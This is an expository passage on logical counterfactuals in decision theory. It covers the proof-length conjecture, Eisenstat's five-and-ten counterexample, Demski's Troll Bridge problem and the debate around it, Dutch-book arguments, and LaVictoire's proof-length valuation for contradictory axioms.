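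*An Approach to Logical Counterfactuals Inspired by the Demski Prior*, from July 2015, suggests one reason that short proofs might matter for counterfactuals. It describes a process that samples sentences and accepts some of them one at a time. If φ→ψ has a simple proof, the process will probably have accepted the simple sentences that the proof needs before it considers ψ. If it has also accepted φ, it must then accept ψ. The argument is informal, and it gives no reason to expect φ to be likely given ψ.

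### What the comparison measures

Once φ→ψ has a short proof, the length of the rival proof depends almost entirely on how hard it is to refute φ:

- Any refutation of φ becomes a proof of φ→¬ψ with a few more lines, by explosion.
- A proof of φ→ψ and a proof of φ→¬ψ together refute φ, because they derive a contradiction from it.

So the lengths of the shortest proof of φ→¬ψ and the shortest refutation of φ differ by at most the length of the short proof of φ→ψ plus a few lines. The conjecture therefore amounts to the claim that whatever follows quickly from a supposition is a legitimate consequence of it, as long as refuting the supposition takes much longer.

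If we count a nonexistent proof as infinitely long, Fallenstein's criterion is the special case in which PA does not refute the supposition. Any definite wrong answer from the criterion, including the one in Fallenstein's own example, is then also a counterexample to the conjecture. Fallenstein pointed out the connection in the discussion of the conjecture, after Sam Eisenstat had proposed a different counterexample.

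### Eisenstat's counterexample

Eisenstat's *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* uses a variant of the five-and-ten problem. The two programs work as follows:

- U() pays 5 for action 2. For action 1 it pays 10 if PA is consistent and nothing if PA is inconsistent.
- A() takes action 1 if PA proves "if A()=1 then U()=10", and otherwise takes action 2.

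Both programs need an oracle. U() uses it to determine whether PA is consistent, and A() uses it to determine whether the proof exists. The agent is a simplified version of the one that searches from the best outcome to the worst. It only has to determine whether it can prove that action 1 yields 10, because action 2 obviously yields 5.

PA is consistent, so it seems clear that action 1 would have yielded 10. A program that always returns 1 gets 10 in this universe, but the depth method gives a different result for A().

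| Depth | PA consistent? | A() | U() | "If A()=1 then U()=0" | "If A()=1 then U()=10" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no | 1 | 0 | true | false |
| 1 | yes | 2 | 5 | true | true |
| 2 and later | yes | 2 | 5 | true | true |

At depth 0 every claim of provability is true, so the agent's search succeeds and it takes action 1. But the agent gets 0, because PA is inconsistent there. At every later depth the search fails, because the sentence the agent tries to prove was false at depth 0. So the agent actually takes action 2 and gets 5.

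The implication with the payoff of 0 is true at every depth, so PA proves it. The implication with the payoff of 10 is false at depth 0, so PA does not prove it.

Eisenstat proves the first of these facts without the table, using Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Let T be PA with two extra axioms, A()=1 and U()≠0. The following argument takes place inside T:

1. After action 1, U() returns 0 if PA is inconsistent. Since U()≠0, PA is consistent.
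2. A() returns 1 only if its search succeeds. Since A()=1, PA proves "if A()=1 then U()=10".
3. PA can verify that this proof exists and work out what A() does as a result. So PA proves A()=1, and therefore also U()=10.
4. If PA also proved "if A()=1 then U()=0", it would prove both U()=10 and U()=0 and would be inconsistent, contrary to step 1. So PA does not prove it.
5. "If A()=1 then U()=0" is equivalent to the negation of "A()=1 and U()≠0". By step 4, PA does not prove this negation, so adding A()=1 and U()≠0 to PA produces no contradiction. But PA with these two additions is T, so T is consistent.

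T has now proved its own consistency. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent theory of this kind can do that, so T is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes "A()=1 and U()≠0", which means it proves "if A()=1 then U()=0".

PA does not prove the opposite, "if A()=1 then U()≠0", because that sentence is false at depth 0, where the agent takes action 1 and gets 0.

One implication has a proof of finite length and its rival has no proof, so under the conjecture the agent would have received 0 if it had taken action 1. PA also proves "if A()=1 then PA is inconsistent" and does not prove the opposite, so under the conjecture PA would have been inconsistent if the agent had taken action 1.

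This is harder to accept than the wrong answer in Fallenstein's example, where the payoff at least depended on something like a prediction of the agent's action. The consistency of PA isn't a prediction of anything the agent does. Eisenstat allows that someone might be unsure and put some probability on both 0 and 10, but even that person disagrees with the conjecture, which rules out 10. Eisenstat also defends the intuition against the proof, arguing that step 2 reasons backward from the action to its cause.

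### The earlier version

Eisenstat first presented the idea in a comment on Garrabrant's conjecture. That version swaps the two actions, so action 1 yields 5 and action 2 yields 10 or 0, and it uses a full proof-based agent with the chicken rule. The argument uses the fixed point theorem, which is supposed to show that the agent takes action 2 exactly when PA proves U()=10. In that case PA would prove its own consistency, so PA would be inconsistent and the agent would get 0. Eisenstat found the fixed-point step opaque, and the later post omits it.

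The later version also avoids a problem with the order of the tests. In the comment, the agent checks action 1 before action 2. If the chicken rule follows this order too, the example fails, as a short calculation shows:

1. If PA is inconsistent, it proves that the agent does not take action 1, so the chicken rule makes the agent take action 1 at once.
2. PA can follow this reasoning. So PA proves that the agent takes action 2 only if PA is consistent, and hence that action 2 pays 10.
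3. The agent finds this proof, takes action 2 and gets 10.

The example works again if the chicken rule tests action 2 first. In the later version, the agent makes only one test, so order does not matter.

### A bounded search

Eisenstat limits the agent's search to PA-proofs of length at most n and leaves U() unchanged. This answers the objection that the counterexample compares a proof with the absence of a proof, while the conjecture is about two proofs of different lengths. Barasz and colleagues similarly describe a version of FairBot that searches only proofs up to a fixed length and still cooperates with its copy if the limit is high enough.

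A() is now an ordinary computation that needs no oracle, and it still returns 2. To see this, suppose there were a proof of "if A()=1 then U()=10" of length n or less. The agent would find it and return 1. That computation can be verified in PA, so PA would prove A()=1. Since PA also proves "if A()=1 then U()=0", it would prove two different payoffs and be inconsistent. So every proof of the intuitive implication is longer than n.

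The unwanted implication still has a short proof. The five steps in T work as before, because step 3 applies to whatever proof the search finds and does not require checking the candidates one by one. The proof's length depends on n only because the proof has to quote the code of A(), which contains n. Writing n in binary takes about log₂ n digits, so the length grows only in proportion to log n.

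The binary form of n = 1,000,000 has 20 digits. Suppose, for illustration, that the proof of the unwanted implication needs 5,000 symbols plus 50 for each binary digit of n.

| Search limit n | Binary digits | Proof of "if A()=1 then U()=0" | Any proof of "if A()=1 then U()=10" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 5,500 | longer than 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 6,000 | longer than 1,000,000 |
| 1,000,000,000,000 | 40 | 7,000 | longer than 1,000,000,000,000 |

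One more binary digit adds 50 symbols to the unwanted proof but doubles n, and so doubles the minimum length of the rival proof, which makes the gap exponential. When n is small, the fixed 5,000 symbols dominate and the example doesn't work. When n is large enough, the example refutes the conjecture whether "much shorter" means half as long or shorter than the square root or the hundredth root of the rival's length.

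(Strictly, the conjecture compares the unwanted implication with "if A()=1 then U()≠0". After action 1 the payoff can only be 10 or 0, so a proof of this sentence needs only a few more lines to become a proof that the payoff is 10. The minimum length of the rival therefore drops by a negligible amount.)

A small extension of Eisenstat's construction shows that the conjecture fails whichever computable function f sets the standard for "much shorter", at least if all the proofs are in PA. Instead of the digits of its search limit, the code of A() can contain a short program that calculates the limit, and the unwanted proof then only has to include that program. Given an increasing function f, let the limit be f(k) for some large number k. The code needs a fixed number of symbols to describe f and about log k digits to write k, so for a large enough k the unwanted proof is shorter than k, while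 every rival proof is longer than f(k).

In the bounded version, unlike the original, PA refutes A()=1. One refutation works through the agent's entire search and checks that no candidate succeeds. With an alphabet of two symbols and a limit of 1,000,000, the number of candidates has more than 300,000 digits, so this refutation is extremely long. There may be much shorter refutations, but none is much shorter than n, because any refutation can be turned into a proof that action 1 pays 10 with little added length.

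Since PA refutes action 1, Fallenstein's criterion gives no answer about it. The conjecture does, as one would want from a theory that can handle refuted actions, but its answer is that the payoff would have been 0. Comparing proof lengths extends the criterion to more cases but repeats the criterion's mistake in them.

### Changing the proof system

Leaving the proof system open gives a defender one more reply. In PA+1 the consistency of PA is an axiom, so "if A()=1 then U()=10" follows in a few lines from the code of U(). This short proof is also the obvious reason to think that 0 is the wrong payoff, so the counterexample looks like just the kind of case that Garrabrant wanted to exclude. The same reply applies to the bounded version, since PA+1 has the short proof there too.

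Restating the conjecture with PA+1 as the official proof system would not be enough. In the original comment, Eisenstat noted that the example also works for theories stronger than PA, provided the theory in the universe program includes the agent's. Replacing PA with PA+1 in both programs therefore produces a counterexample to the restated conjecture. The observer has to use a system stronger than the one mentioned in the programs to get the intuitive answer. Patrick LaVictoire's *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* builds this requirement into a revised conjecture, which adds consistency statements to the axioms before comparing the proofs.

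## Should the agent believe the unwelcome proof?

Eisenstat's example refutes the conjecture only if 0 is the wrong payoff. PA proves "if A()=1 then U()=0", so anyone who says the agent would have received 10 prefers an intuition to a proof. Eisenstat gives a reason for preferring the intuition in this case. Others think the agent should believe the proof, and most of the debate has been about a retelling of the problem with a bridge and a troll.

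### Reasoning from effect to cause

The proof assumes that the agent takes action 1, then deduces that the agent's search for a proof succeeded. This inference is valid because the code returns 1 only after a successful search. But the search would cause the action, so Eisenstat calls the inference "causally backwards" in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*.

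If we hear a fire alarm, we can infer that there is smoke, but we don't suppose that pressing the alarm button would fill the building with smoke. Causal decision theory gets this right by cutting the arrows that lead into the action. Eisenstat wants a similar cut for mathematical facts, and thinks the example shows that nobody has a good one yet.

In this example, it is enough to make a crude cut by deleting the code of A() and treating its output as a free choice between 1 and 2. PA then proves that action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, but it doesn't prove either payoff unconditionally. So the definite answer of 0 depends on the agent's code.

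The crude cut doesn't work in general, for the same reason that causal decision theory fails when there are two copies of a program. If the predictor in Newcomb's problem runs a program that is equivalent to A() but written differently, the cut leaves the prediction fixed when the action changes, so the agent takes both boxes.

### What a reasoner limited to PA may conclude

A commenter on Garrabrant's conjecture partly defended the proof, suggesting that the agent might consistently reason that if it took the risky action of its own free will, it would make PA inconsistent and lose the payoff. The commenter mostly didn't believe this argument, but thought it made the counterfactual a little more legitimate.

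Eisenstat considered a more careful defense, from discussions at the workshop, that a counterfactual may be right or wrong only relative to a state of knowledge. We know that PA is consistent whatever the agent does, so for us the answer is 10. A reasoner limited to PA does not know this, so it may be right, given what it knows, to treat the consistency of PA as depending on the agent's action.

Eisenstat replies that it would make sense for PA to contain too little information to settle what action 1 would bring, in which case it should not prove any particular payoff. Instead, PA proves a definite one. If we read its theorems as counterfactuals, they describe a mechanism by which the agent controls whether arithmetic is consistent, but the problem includes no such mechanism.

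The crude cut supports this reply. A reasoner that doesn't know whether PA is consistent, and ignores the agent's code, can't rule out either payoff. It arrives at 0 only by combining its ignorance with the fact that this agent would take action 1 only after a successful search. So a defender of the proof has to claim both that counterfactuals depend on knowledge and that an agent should use what it knows about its own code when it asks what its actions would lead to.

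### Troll Bridge

Abram Demski's *Troll Bridge* (2019) made the problem easier to discuss. It credits the results to Eisenstat and tentatively credits the story to Benson-Tilsen. An agent wants to cross a bridge. A troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses it for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic, and will otherwise leave it alone. The agent can instead wade through the stream, which is worse than crossing safely but better than being blown up.

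In the formal version, crossing has a payoff of 10 if PA is consistent and −10 if PA is inconsistent, and the stream has a payoff of 0. This is Eisenstat's problem with different numbers. Subtracting 5 from each of the original payoffs of 10, 0 and 5, then doubling, gives 10, −10 and 0.

Demski's agent takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. To keep the proof short, we can use an agent that crosses if PA proves "if the agent crosses, the payoff is 10", and otherwise takes the stream. Let L be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". The following argument takes place inside PA:

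1. Suppose that PA proves L, and suppose that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if its search succeeded, so PA also proves "if the agent crosses, the payoff is 10".
3. PA can verify that this proof exists, and so PA proves that the agent crosses.
4. PA therefore proves that the payoff is both 10 and −10, so PA is inconsistent.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff really is −10.

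So PA proves that if L has a proof, L is true. By Löb's theorem, PA proves L. The agent does not cross, because if it did, PA would be inconsistent by the same steps.

(Demski's version supposes first that the agent crosses, and applies Löb's theorem while that supposition is still in force. A commenter pointed out that this is not valid in general. Supposing the provability of L first, as above, avoids the problem, because nothing remains assumed by the time the theorem comes in.)

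Demski objects to the agent's certainty that the bridge would have blown up, but not to its choice of the stream. The agent acts only on proofs, and it cannot prove that its own logic is consistent, so it cannot prove that the bridge is safe. An agent in this position should presumably be unsure whether the bridge would have blown up.

The commenter Stuart objected that the argument depends on details of the code, such as what the agent does when its search finds nothing. Demski replied that an agent's good sense shouldn't depend on its default action, and that one could change the troll to match the agent, for instance by having it also blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses by default. Then the agent would no longer seem to control the consistency of PA, but it would still reject crossing for a circular reason. Demski had not checked the proof for that variant in detail.

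### An agent that can weigh risks

The version with probabilities is harder to defend, because there the agent also seems to make the wrong choice. This agent gives probability 0 to anything that its logic refutes. It follows a form of the chicken rule, which makes it cross if it gives probability 0 to crossing, and stay off the bridge if it gives probability 0 to not crossing. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and chooses the stream in a tie. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule.

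Again let L be "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". Suppose that the agent's logic proves L and that the agent crosses. The agent is certain of L, so it expects −10 from crossing and can't have crossed for the higher expected payoff. It must have crossed because of the chicken rule, so the troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10. This proves that L is true if it is provable, so by Löb's theorem L is provable. The agent therefore becomes certain of L and takes the stream.

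We would expect such an agent to take a calculated risk. If it thought the bridge had a 99% chance of holding, crossing would be worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8, compared with 0 for the stream. But because of the proof, the agent is certain that the bridge would explode if it crossed. Demski notes that it would therefore refuse to cross even if the explosion were worth −0.000001 instead of −10.

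One commenter, Andrew Sauer, thought that an agent with realistic uncertainty about mathematics would cross. Demski answered that such an agent still becomes certain of a sentence once it sees a proof, and this proof is short. Another objection was that Löb's theorem concerns everything PA proves, while a real agent searches only some proofs. Demski replied that a bounded version of the theorem, due to Andrew Critch, should cover that case with some extra assumptions.

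Experience may not help either. Logical induction is a method that assigns probabilities to mathematical sentences by simulating a market in which traders bet on them. Demski considers an agent that uses this method, faces the bridge repeatedly, and sometimes crosses at random to learn what happens. Here the troll also punishes random crossings. Demski claims, without giving the proof, that the agent may cross successfully for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the Löbian argument and stops.

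An agent that learned only by trial and error, without logic, could keep crossing indefinitely if it initially expected a good enough result. Demski considers this a different problem because the outcome depends on the agent's initial beliefs, whereas the agent in Troll Bridge refuses to cross whatever it believed at the start.

### In defense of not crossing

Several readers thought the agent was reasoning well. One summarized the argument as follows. If the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which amounts to proving its own consistency. Only an inconsistent theory can do that, so the bridge would blow up, and the agent should not cross. Demski accepted the summary and agreed that the reasoning was not obviously pathological.

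Demski questions where the presumption of insanity comes from. In a chess analogy, a player can force checkmate in four moves by exposing the queen. The player reasons that only poor players expose their queens and that a poor player would bungle the next three moves, so the sacrifice would fail. This is a mistake, because the player should work out the move's consequences before judging whether it is foolish.

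The commenter was not convinced, arguing that a player whose skill varies from day to day can sensibly treat a dumb-looking move as a sign of a bad day. Demski conceded this, but maintained that the inference makes no sense if the only reason the move looks dumb is that the player would be likely to play badly after making it. Demski could imagine deciding that the proof-based agent's reasoning was sane, because that agent never acts without proof and so has a separate reason to avoid the bridge. The agent with probabilities has no such reason, and Demski thought its reasoning was completely wrong.

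Another reader defended the idea that the agent controls whether PA is consistent. The reader argued that a ball that both stopped and kept rolling would make PA inconsistent, and that an agent unsure of PA's consistency can't rule this out. An agent that did something its source code rules out would also make PA inconsistent. Demski replied that PA proves the ball won't both stop and keep rolling, without needing to prove its own consistency. Demski did not directly object to the idea of control, but found it absurd that the agent was sure of the explosion, in a sense, only because it was sure of it. The reader answered that the agent was right about what kind of agent it was, and that anyone who saw an agent with this code step onto the bridge could conclude that PA was inconsistent.

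That last point is correct, and it suggests a compromise. A third commenter proposed that the agent's conditionals are right for an outside observer but wrong for the agent while it is deciding, and Demski agreed. An observer who sees the agent start to cross has learned something about the search that caused the crossing and should expect an explosion, whereas the agent has not yet seen itself do anything.

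Another objection is that the troll is unfair. In an exchange collected in *All of Chantiel's Comments + Replies*, Chantiel doubted that any definition of a "bad reason" would defeat the kind of agents Demski was criticizing without also defeating all the others. Demski answered that the definition should suit the theory being criticized, so that the theory's own supporters would agree that the reason was bad. Some supporters of proof-based agents do not agree, because they think it makes perfect sense for the agent to believe that it controls the consistency of PA in this case. Demski regards this as the crux of the dispute.

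### Matching conditionals without computing them

*My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (April 2021) made Demski's own position clearer. It starts from evidential decision theory, which rates an action by the payoff the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken the action. Proof-based agents do something similar when they add an action to their axioms and see what follows. Demski thinks this method gives the right numbers in nearly all real situations, but that an agent shouldn't calculate them this way.

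The argument for the numbers is a Dutch book, a set of bets that an agent accepts one by one although together they guarantee a loss. Suppose an agent thinks there is a 20% chance it will take a certain action. It expects a payoff of 10 if it learns that it took the action, but its counterfactual expectation for the action is 0. A bookmaker offers a contract that pays the actual payoff minus 5, in cents, if the agent takes the action, and nothing otherwise.

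Before deciding, the agent uses its ordinary conditional expectation. It values the contract at 0.2 × (10 − 5) = 1 cent and buys it for half a cent. When it decides, it switches to its counterfactual expectation. The contract now seems to pay −5 if it takes the action and nothing if it does not, so the agent sells it back for a tenth of a cent. It has lost 0.4 cents whatever it does. If the counterfactual expectation is the higher of the two, the bookmaker reverses the contract, so the agent is safe only if the two expectations are equal.

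Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) make a parallel argument against causal decision theory in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*. They describe a single choice in which the theory recommends an option that loses money on average, and extend it to a series of choices with a guaranteed loss.

Demski's argument assumes that the agent is unsure of its action until it decides, and that it doesn't expect the small bet to influence that action. The argument is also weaker for unlikely actions, because the possible loss is proportional to the action's probability. Demski noted this in an earlier version, *Dutch-Booking CDT* (2019), and wondered how much weight such arguments deserve. In the example above, an agent that was certain not to take the action would value the contract at nothing and could not lose. So the argument does not constrain beliefs about actions that the agent has ruled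 out, which are the hardest cases for a theory of logical counterfactuals.

Even so, the argument favors conditional expectations, which give the wrong answer at the bridge. One could avoid this by never letting the agent become quite certain of what it proves. Demski finds this unprincipled, because improving the agent's beliefs would then make its decisions worse. The solution should work for an agent that "respects logic", meaning it gives probability 1 to what it can prove and 0 to what it can refute, within some limit on proof length.

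Demski's way out is to let the agent's *beliefs* respect logic while its counterfactual expectations need not. Suppose that the agent's counterfactual expectations are 10 for crossing and 0 for the stream, and that its conditional expectations happen to be the same. No bookmaker can exploit it. Now try to run the Löbian argument:

1. Suppose that the agent's logic proves L, that crossing leads to −10.
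2. The conditional expectation for crossing falls to −10. The counterfactual expectation can stay at 10, because nothing forces it to follow the proof.
3. The agent may therefore cross because crossing looks good to it, and not because of a chicken rule. The troll leaves the bridge alone and the payoff is 10.

The provability of L no longer implies L, so Löb's theorem does not apply and the proof of L never appears. The conditional expectation can then stay at 10 as well. The two expectations would differ only in a hypothetical case the agent never encounters.

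### What is missing from this solution

In this example the two expectations match by stipulation, and Demski had not constructed a method that would make them match in general. One obstacle appears in a repeated version of Newcomb's problem with 1 in the small box and 10 in the large one. An agent that takes only the large box receives 10 but may still believe that taking both would have brought 11. It never sees what would have happened, so it may never correct the belief. Demski wanted extra constraints that would make counterfactual and conditional expectations converge as the agent gains experience, but not constraints so strict that a proof about crossing would settle the matter again.

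A commenter raised the more basic objection that the problem may return if the agent gets its counterfactuals from some system X instead of PA. A new troll could blow up the bridge if X is inconsistent, and if X allows roughly the same steps as PA, including Löb's theorem, the same argument works inside X. Demski replied that X should be much too weak for this, because counterfactuals may violate logic. But Demski called it a serious concern that an agent might learn to trust a logic like PA and then fall for the argument after all.

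Demski also conceded that the proposal only *permits* a rational agent to cross and does not show that refusing is irrational. The commenter later replied that an agent could just as well start with the fixed belief that crossing brings −10. Such an agent would stay off the bridge and never test the belief.

The original post called the problem of counterfactuals "mostly settled". Demski later wrote in the discussion that the claim should have been more modest, since the mathematics remained to be done. Another reader later outlined a theory under which the agent was supposed to cross the bridge and avoid the Dutch book, but had not fully formalized it.

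### The premise each side gives up

Anyone who thinks the agent should believe the proof must give up the idea that a choice leaves unrelated mathematical facts unchanged. On this view, arithmetic would have been inconsistent if the agent had crossed. In the probabilistic version, they must also accept that an agent can be right to turn down a likely gain of 10 to avoid a loss of 0.000001.

Anyone who thinks the agent should cross has to give up the rule that a proof of "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10" settles what would happen if it crossed. Chantiel objected that an agent without this rule would be ignoring conclusive evidence, and might make mistakes elsewhere. Demski called this "precisely the sacrifice I'm making". In Demski's view, the proof isn't evidence about the counterfactual, and an agent that has safely crossed many such bridges has better evidence.

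The second sacrifice seems smaller, because the principle of explosion already requires everyone to give up the rule for actions that PA refutes. Troll Bridge, like Fallenstein's example, extends the exception to an action that PA does not refute.

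## Can short proofs from contradictory axioms be trusted?

In Eisenstat's example, PA proves the wrong payoff for action 1. Adding the true axiom Con(PA), which states that PA is consistent, lets us prove the right payoff in a few lines, but also lets us prove that the agent doesn't take action 1. If we then add "the agent takes action 1" as another axiom, the axioms contradict each other and prove every payoff. Logicians would normally discard such a theory, but Patrick LaVictoire, in discussions with Jonathan Lee and Holger Dell at a later workshop, proposed keeping it. Even a contradictory theory has a shortest proof of each sentence, and perhaps the short proofs are reliable as long as the shortest proof of a contradiction is much longer.

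### A score based on proof length

LaVictoire's post, *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*, starts from a set of axioms S. The distance d(φ) is the length of the shortest proof of φ from S, or infinity if there is no proof. The valuation of φ compares this with the distance of its negation:

ν(φ) = d(¬φ) / (d(¬φ) + d(φ))

The valuation is near 1 if φ is much easier to prove than to refute, and near 0 if it is much easier to refute. If S proves φ and does not refute it, d(¬φ) is infinite and the valuation counts as 1. If S neither proves nor refutes φ, the formula gives no value, though LaVictoire suggests 1/2 would be natural.

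In the new case, S is contradictory, so d(φ) and d(¬φ) are both finite. Let N be the length of the shortest proof of a contradiction from S. By explosion, one more line turns that proof into a proof of any sentence, so no distance exceeds N+1. A proof of φ and a proof of ¬φ together make a contradiction, so d(φ) + d(¬φ) is at least N, ignoring the line that joins them.

Suppose the shortest contradiction has 1,000 lines and φ has a proof of 10 lines. Then the shortest proof of ¬φ has between 990 and 1,001 lines. The valuation of φ is therefore between 990/1,000 and 1,001/1,011, both about 0.99.

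No sentence can have a valuation of 0 or 1 in a contradictory theory, because every distance is between 1 and N+1, which puts every valuation between 1/(N+2) and (N+1)/(N+2). For N = 1,000 these limits are about 0.001 and 0.999, but for N = 4 they are 1/6 and 5/6. LaVictoire thinks this may be an advantage. A mathematician could say a fair amount about what mathematics would be like if Fermat's Last Theorem were false, presumably because its proof is so long, but hardly anything about what it would be like if 1+1 were 3.

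Naive set theory is an awkward case, as LaVictoire admits. Its axioms lead quickly to Russell's paradox, about the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. Yet mathematicians reasoned mostly sensibly with these axioms before anyone noticed the paradox. The valuation depends on the shortest contradiction that exists, whether or not anyone has found it.

### Eisenstat's example again

In Eisenstat's example, action 1 gives utility 10 if PA is consistent and 0 otherwise. Let the axioms be PA, Con(PA) and A()=1. U()=10 has a very short proof because it follows directly from these axioms and the code of U(). Proving U()=0 from the same axioms apparently requires the contradiction, which comes from Eisenstat's argument. If the agent takes action 1, its search succeeded, so PA proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA is inconsistent.

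This argument, written out in full, includes a proof of Gödel's theorem inside PA, so it is much longer than the proof of U()=10. With the illustrative lengths used above, 10 lines and 1,000 lines, the payoff of 10 gets a valuation of about 0.99 and the payoff of 0 about 0.01. LaVictoire concedes that a much shorter proof of U()=0 might exist but thinks the example works.

The short proof uses the code of U() but not the agent's code. The long proof begins with an inference from the action back to the search that caused it, which is the step Eisenstat objected to. So in this example, comparing proof lengths happens to rule out the backward reasoning without any definition of cause and effect.

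LaVictoire says that the same reasoning covers Fallenstein's example, where action 1 gives the best payoff unless PA proves that the agent does not take it. Working through the proofs suggests a much smaller margin. Con(PA) and A()=1 do not yield the best payoff directly, because we also have to show that PA does not refute action 1. To show this, we look at the agent's code:

1. The agent takes action 1 only if PA proves that action 1 leads to the best payoff. (It would also take action 1 after a proof that this leads to the middle payoff, but such a proof would refute action 1, and PA would then prove the best payoff from it as well.)
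2. PA can verify that this proof exists, so PA proves that the agent takes action 1.
3. Since PA is consistent, it does not also prove that the agent avoids action 1. So the payoff is the best one.

Now the proof of the *right* payoff goes backward from the action to the search. It also shares most of its steps with the proof of the contradiction, which continues by showing that PA proves the best payoff, and hence its own consistency, and then applies Gödel's theorem. Some of the work of proving Gödel's theorem is shared too, because step 2 relies on the fact that whenever PA proves a sentence, PA also proves that it does, and checking this fact inside PA is a large part of a full proof of Gödel's theorem. The right payoff still has the shorter proof by this route, but the difference may be too small to give it a valuation near 1.

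### The revised conjecture

LaVictoire's conjecture is about modal agents in modal universes, meaning programs whose behavior we can describe with formulas built from □ and the logical connectives. It says that for all sufficiently large n, a statement of the form "if A()=a, then U()=u" is correct exactly when U()=u has a high valuation from the axioms of PA+n together with A()=a. In particular, suppose that PA+n has a short proof of "if A()=a, then U()=u" and no comparably short proof of A()≠a. Then, according to the conjecture, u is the only payoff with this property, and it is what the agent would have received.

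The restriction to modal programs ensures that some PA+n proves what the agent and the universe do. If a is the action the agent actually takes, the axioms are then consistent and the actual payoff has a valuation of exactly 1. If a is any other action, the axioms contradict each other and the valuation depends on proof lengths. The conjecture therefore gives an answer in exactly the cases where Fallenstein's criterion, applied to the same PA+n, gives none.

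The counterfactuals are third-person. An agent that chose its actions by comparing valuations would not be a modal agent, and LaVictoire makes no claim about how it would behave. LaVictoire was not very confident in the conjecture as stated, but hoped that a counterexample would be enlightening or that an improved valuation would be useful. LaVictoire later added a note that the conjecture fails, citing another counterexample by Eisenstat.

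### Can two payoffs both score high?

The uniqueness claim, at least, has a simple proof in the comments on the post. Suppose again that the shortest contradiction has 1,000 lines, and that PA proves 10≠0 in 10 lines. A proof of U()=10, a proof of U()=0 and the proof of 10≠0 together make a contradiction. So the first two together have at least 990 lines, and the longer one has at least 495. The payoff with the longer proof has a refutation of at most about 1,000 lines, so its valuation is at most about 1,000/1,495, or 0.67.

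In general, if it takes k lines to prove that two payoffs are different, the lower of their valuations is at most 2N/(3N−k), which is close to 2/3 when k is small compared with N. In fact, the two valuations cannot both be that high, because a proof of either payoff, together with the proof that the payoffs are different, refutes the other. If each payoff has a proof of about 500 lines, each also has a refutation of about that length, and both valuations are about 1/2. The two valuations add up to at most about 1+k/N, so a valuation clearly above 1/2 is enough to single out one payoff.

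The proof shows that at most one payoff has a high valuation, but possibly none does. One reader asked about a version of Newcomb's problem with a predictor of limited power, where the agent gets the million only if a sufficiently short proof shows that it takes one box. The problem doesn't translate into modal universes. For the nearest equivalent, the person who replied guessed that a full box and an empty box would each get a valuation of about 1/2 on the supposition that the agent takes one box.

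### When the valuations add up

If ν were a probability, the valuations of "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ" would always add up to the valuation of φ. LaVictoire shows that this is approximately true, with an error of order n/N, if one of φ, ¬φ, ψ and ¬ψ has a proof of length n, where n is much smaller than N.

The reason is that d(ψ) and d(¬ψ) always add up to at least about N, so changing either of them by n lines changes the valuation by at most about n/N. There are three cases:

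- **φ has a short proof.** Then "φ and ψ" is about as hard to prove as ψ, and about as hard to refute. The same holds for "φ and not ψ" and ¬ψ. The valuations of ψ and ¬ψ add up to 1, and the valuation of φ is also close to 1.
- **φ has a short refutation.** This also refutes both combinations, so all three valuations are close to 0.
- **ψ or ¬ψ has a short proof.** Then one combination has a short refutation and a valuation near 0, while the other is about as hard to prove and refute as φ.

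A short proof that links φ and ψ is not always enough. In LaVictoire's example, φ and θ are two sentences whose shortest proofs have nothing to do with each other or with the contradiction, and ψ is the sentence "φ and θ". So φ follows from ψ at once. If the shortest contradiction has 600 lines, the lengths might be as follows:

| Sentence | Shortest proof | Shortest refutation | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
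| φ | 300 | 600 | 2/3 |
| ψ, or "φ and θ" | 500 | 600 | 6/11 |
| φ and not ψ | 600 | at least 200 | at least 1/4 |

The valuation of "φ and ψ" is the same as that of ψ, apart from a few lines of proof length. So the valuations of "φ and ψ" and "φ and not ψ" add up to at least 6/11 + 1/4, or about 0.80, while the valuation of φ is only 0.67. A reader pointed out that a short proof in the other direction, from φ to ψ, makes the two valuations add up to that of φ. In that case "φ and not ψ" is easy to refute, and "φ and ψ" is about as hard to prove or refute as φ.

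LaVictoire did not know whether this failure could be turned into a counterexample to the conjecture. The conjecture requires the right payoff to have the highest score, which is possible even if the scores are not probabilities. *Counterfactual Induction* later uses a generalized valuation for a reasoner that learns.

### Does the gap grow?

The conjecture relies on the proof of a contradiction being much longer than the proof of the right payoff. In the easiest cases, such as the agent that does a long calculation before taking the ten, we can make the difference as large as we like. If the shortest refutation of A()=5 has to follow a million-step calculation, while U()=5 follows from A()=5 in 10 lines, the valuation of U()=5 is about 0.99999, and a longer calculation would bring it closer to 1.

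Eisenstat's original example has no such calculation to lengthen. Once Con(PA) is an axiom, the contradiction takes a proof of Gödel's theorem plus some steps about the agent's code, and its length is fixed. Moving up the series of theories doesn't help. PA+2 has all the axioms of PA+1, so any proof in PA+1 is also a proof in PA+2, and shortest proofs can only get shorter or stay the same. (This gives the phrase "for all sufficiently large n" a clear meaning. Lengths are whole numbers, so a length that never increases must eventually stop changing, and then the valuations stop changing too.)

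*A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* makes the gap exponential by having the agent search only for proofs up to a certain length, but the wrong payoff is then the one with the shorter proof. With Con(PA) and A()=1 as axioms, the right payoff again has a short proof. The contradiction still follows by the argument from Gödel's theorem, whose length in symbols grows only with the number of digits in the search limit. The proof of U()=10 also has to quote the agent's code, including those digits, so raising the limit does not make the ratio between the two lengths grow indefinitely.

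Eisenstat's construction can therefore make the original conjecture fail by any computable margin. The revised conjecture gets the same example right by a fixed margin, which is mostly the length of the proof of one famous theorem.

### Adding a theorem as an axiom

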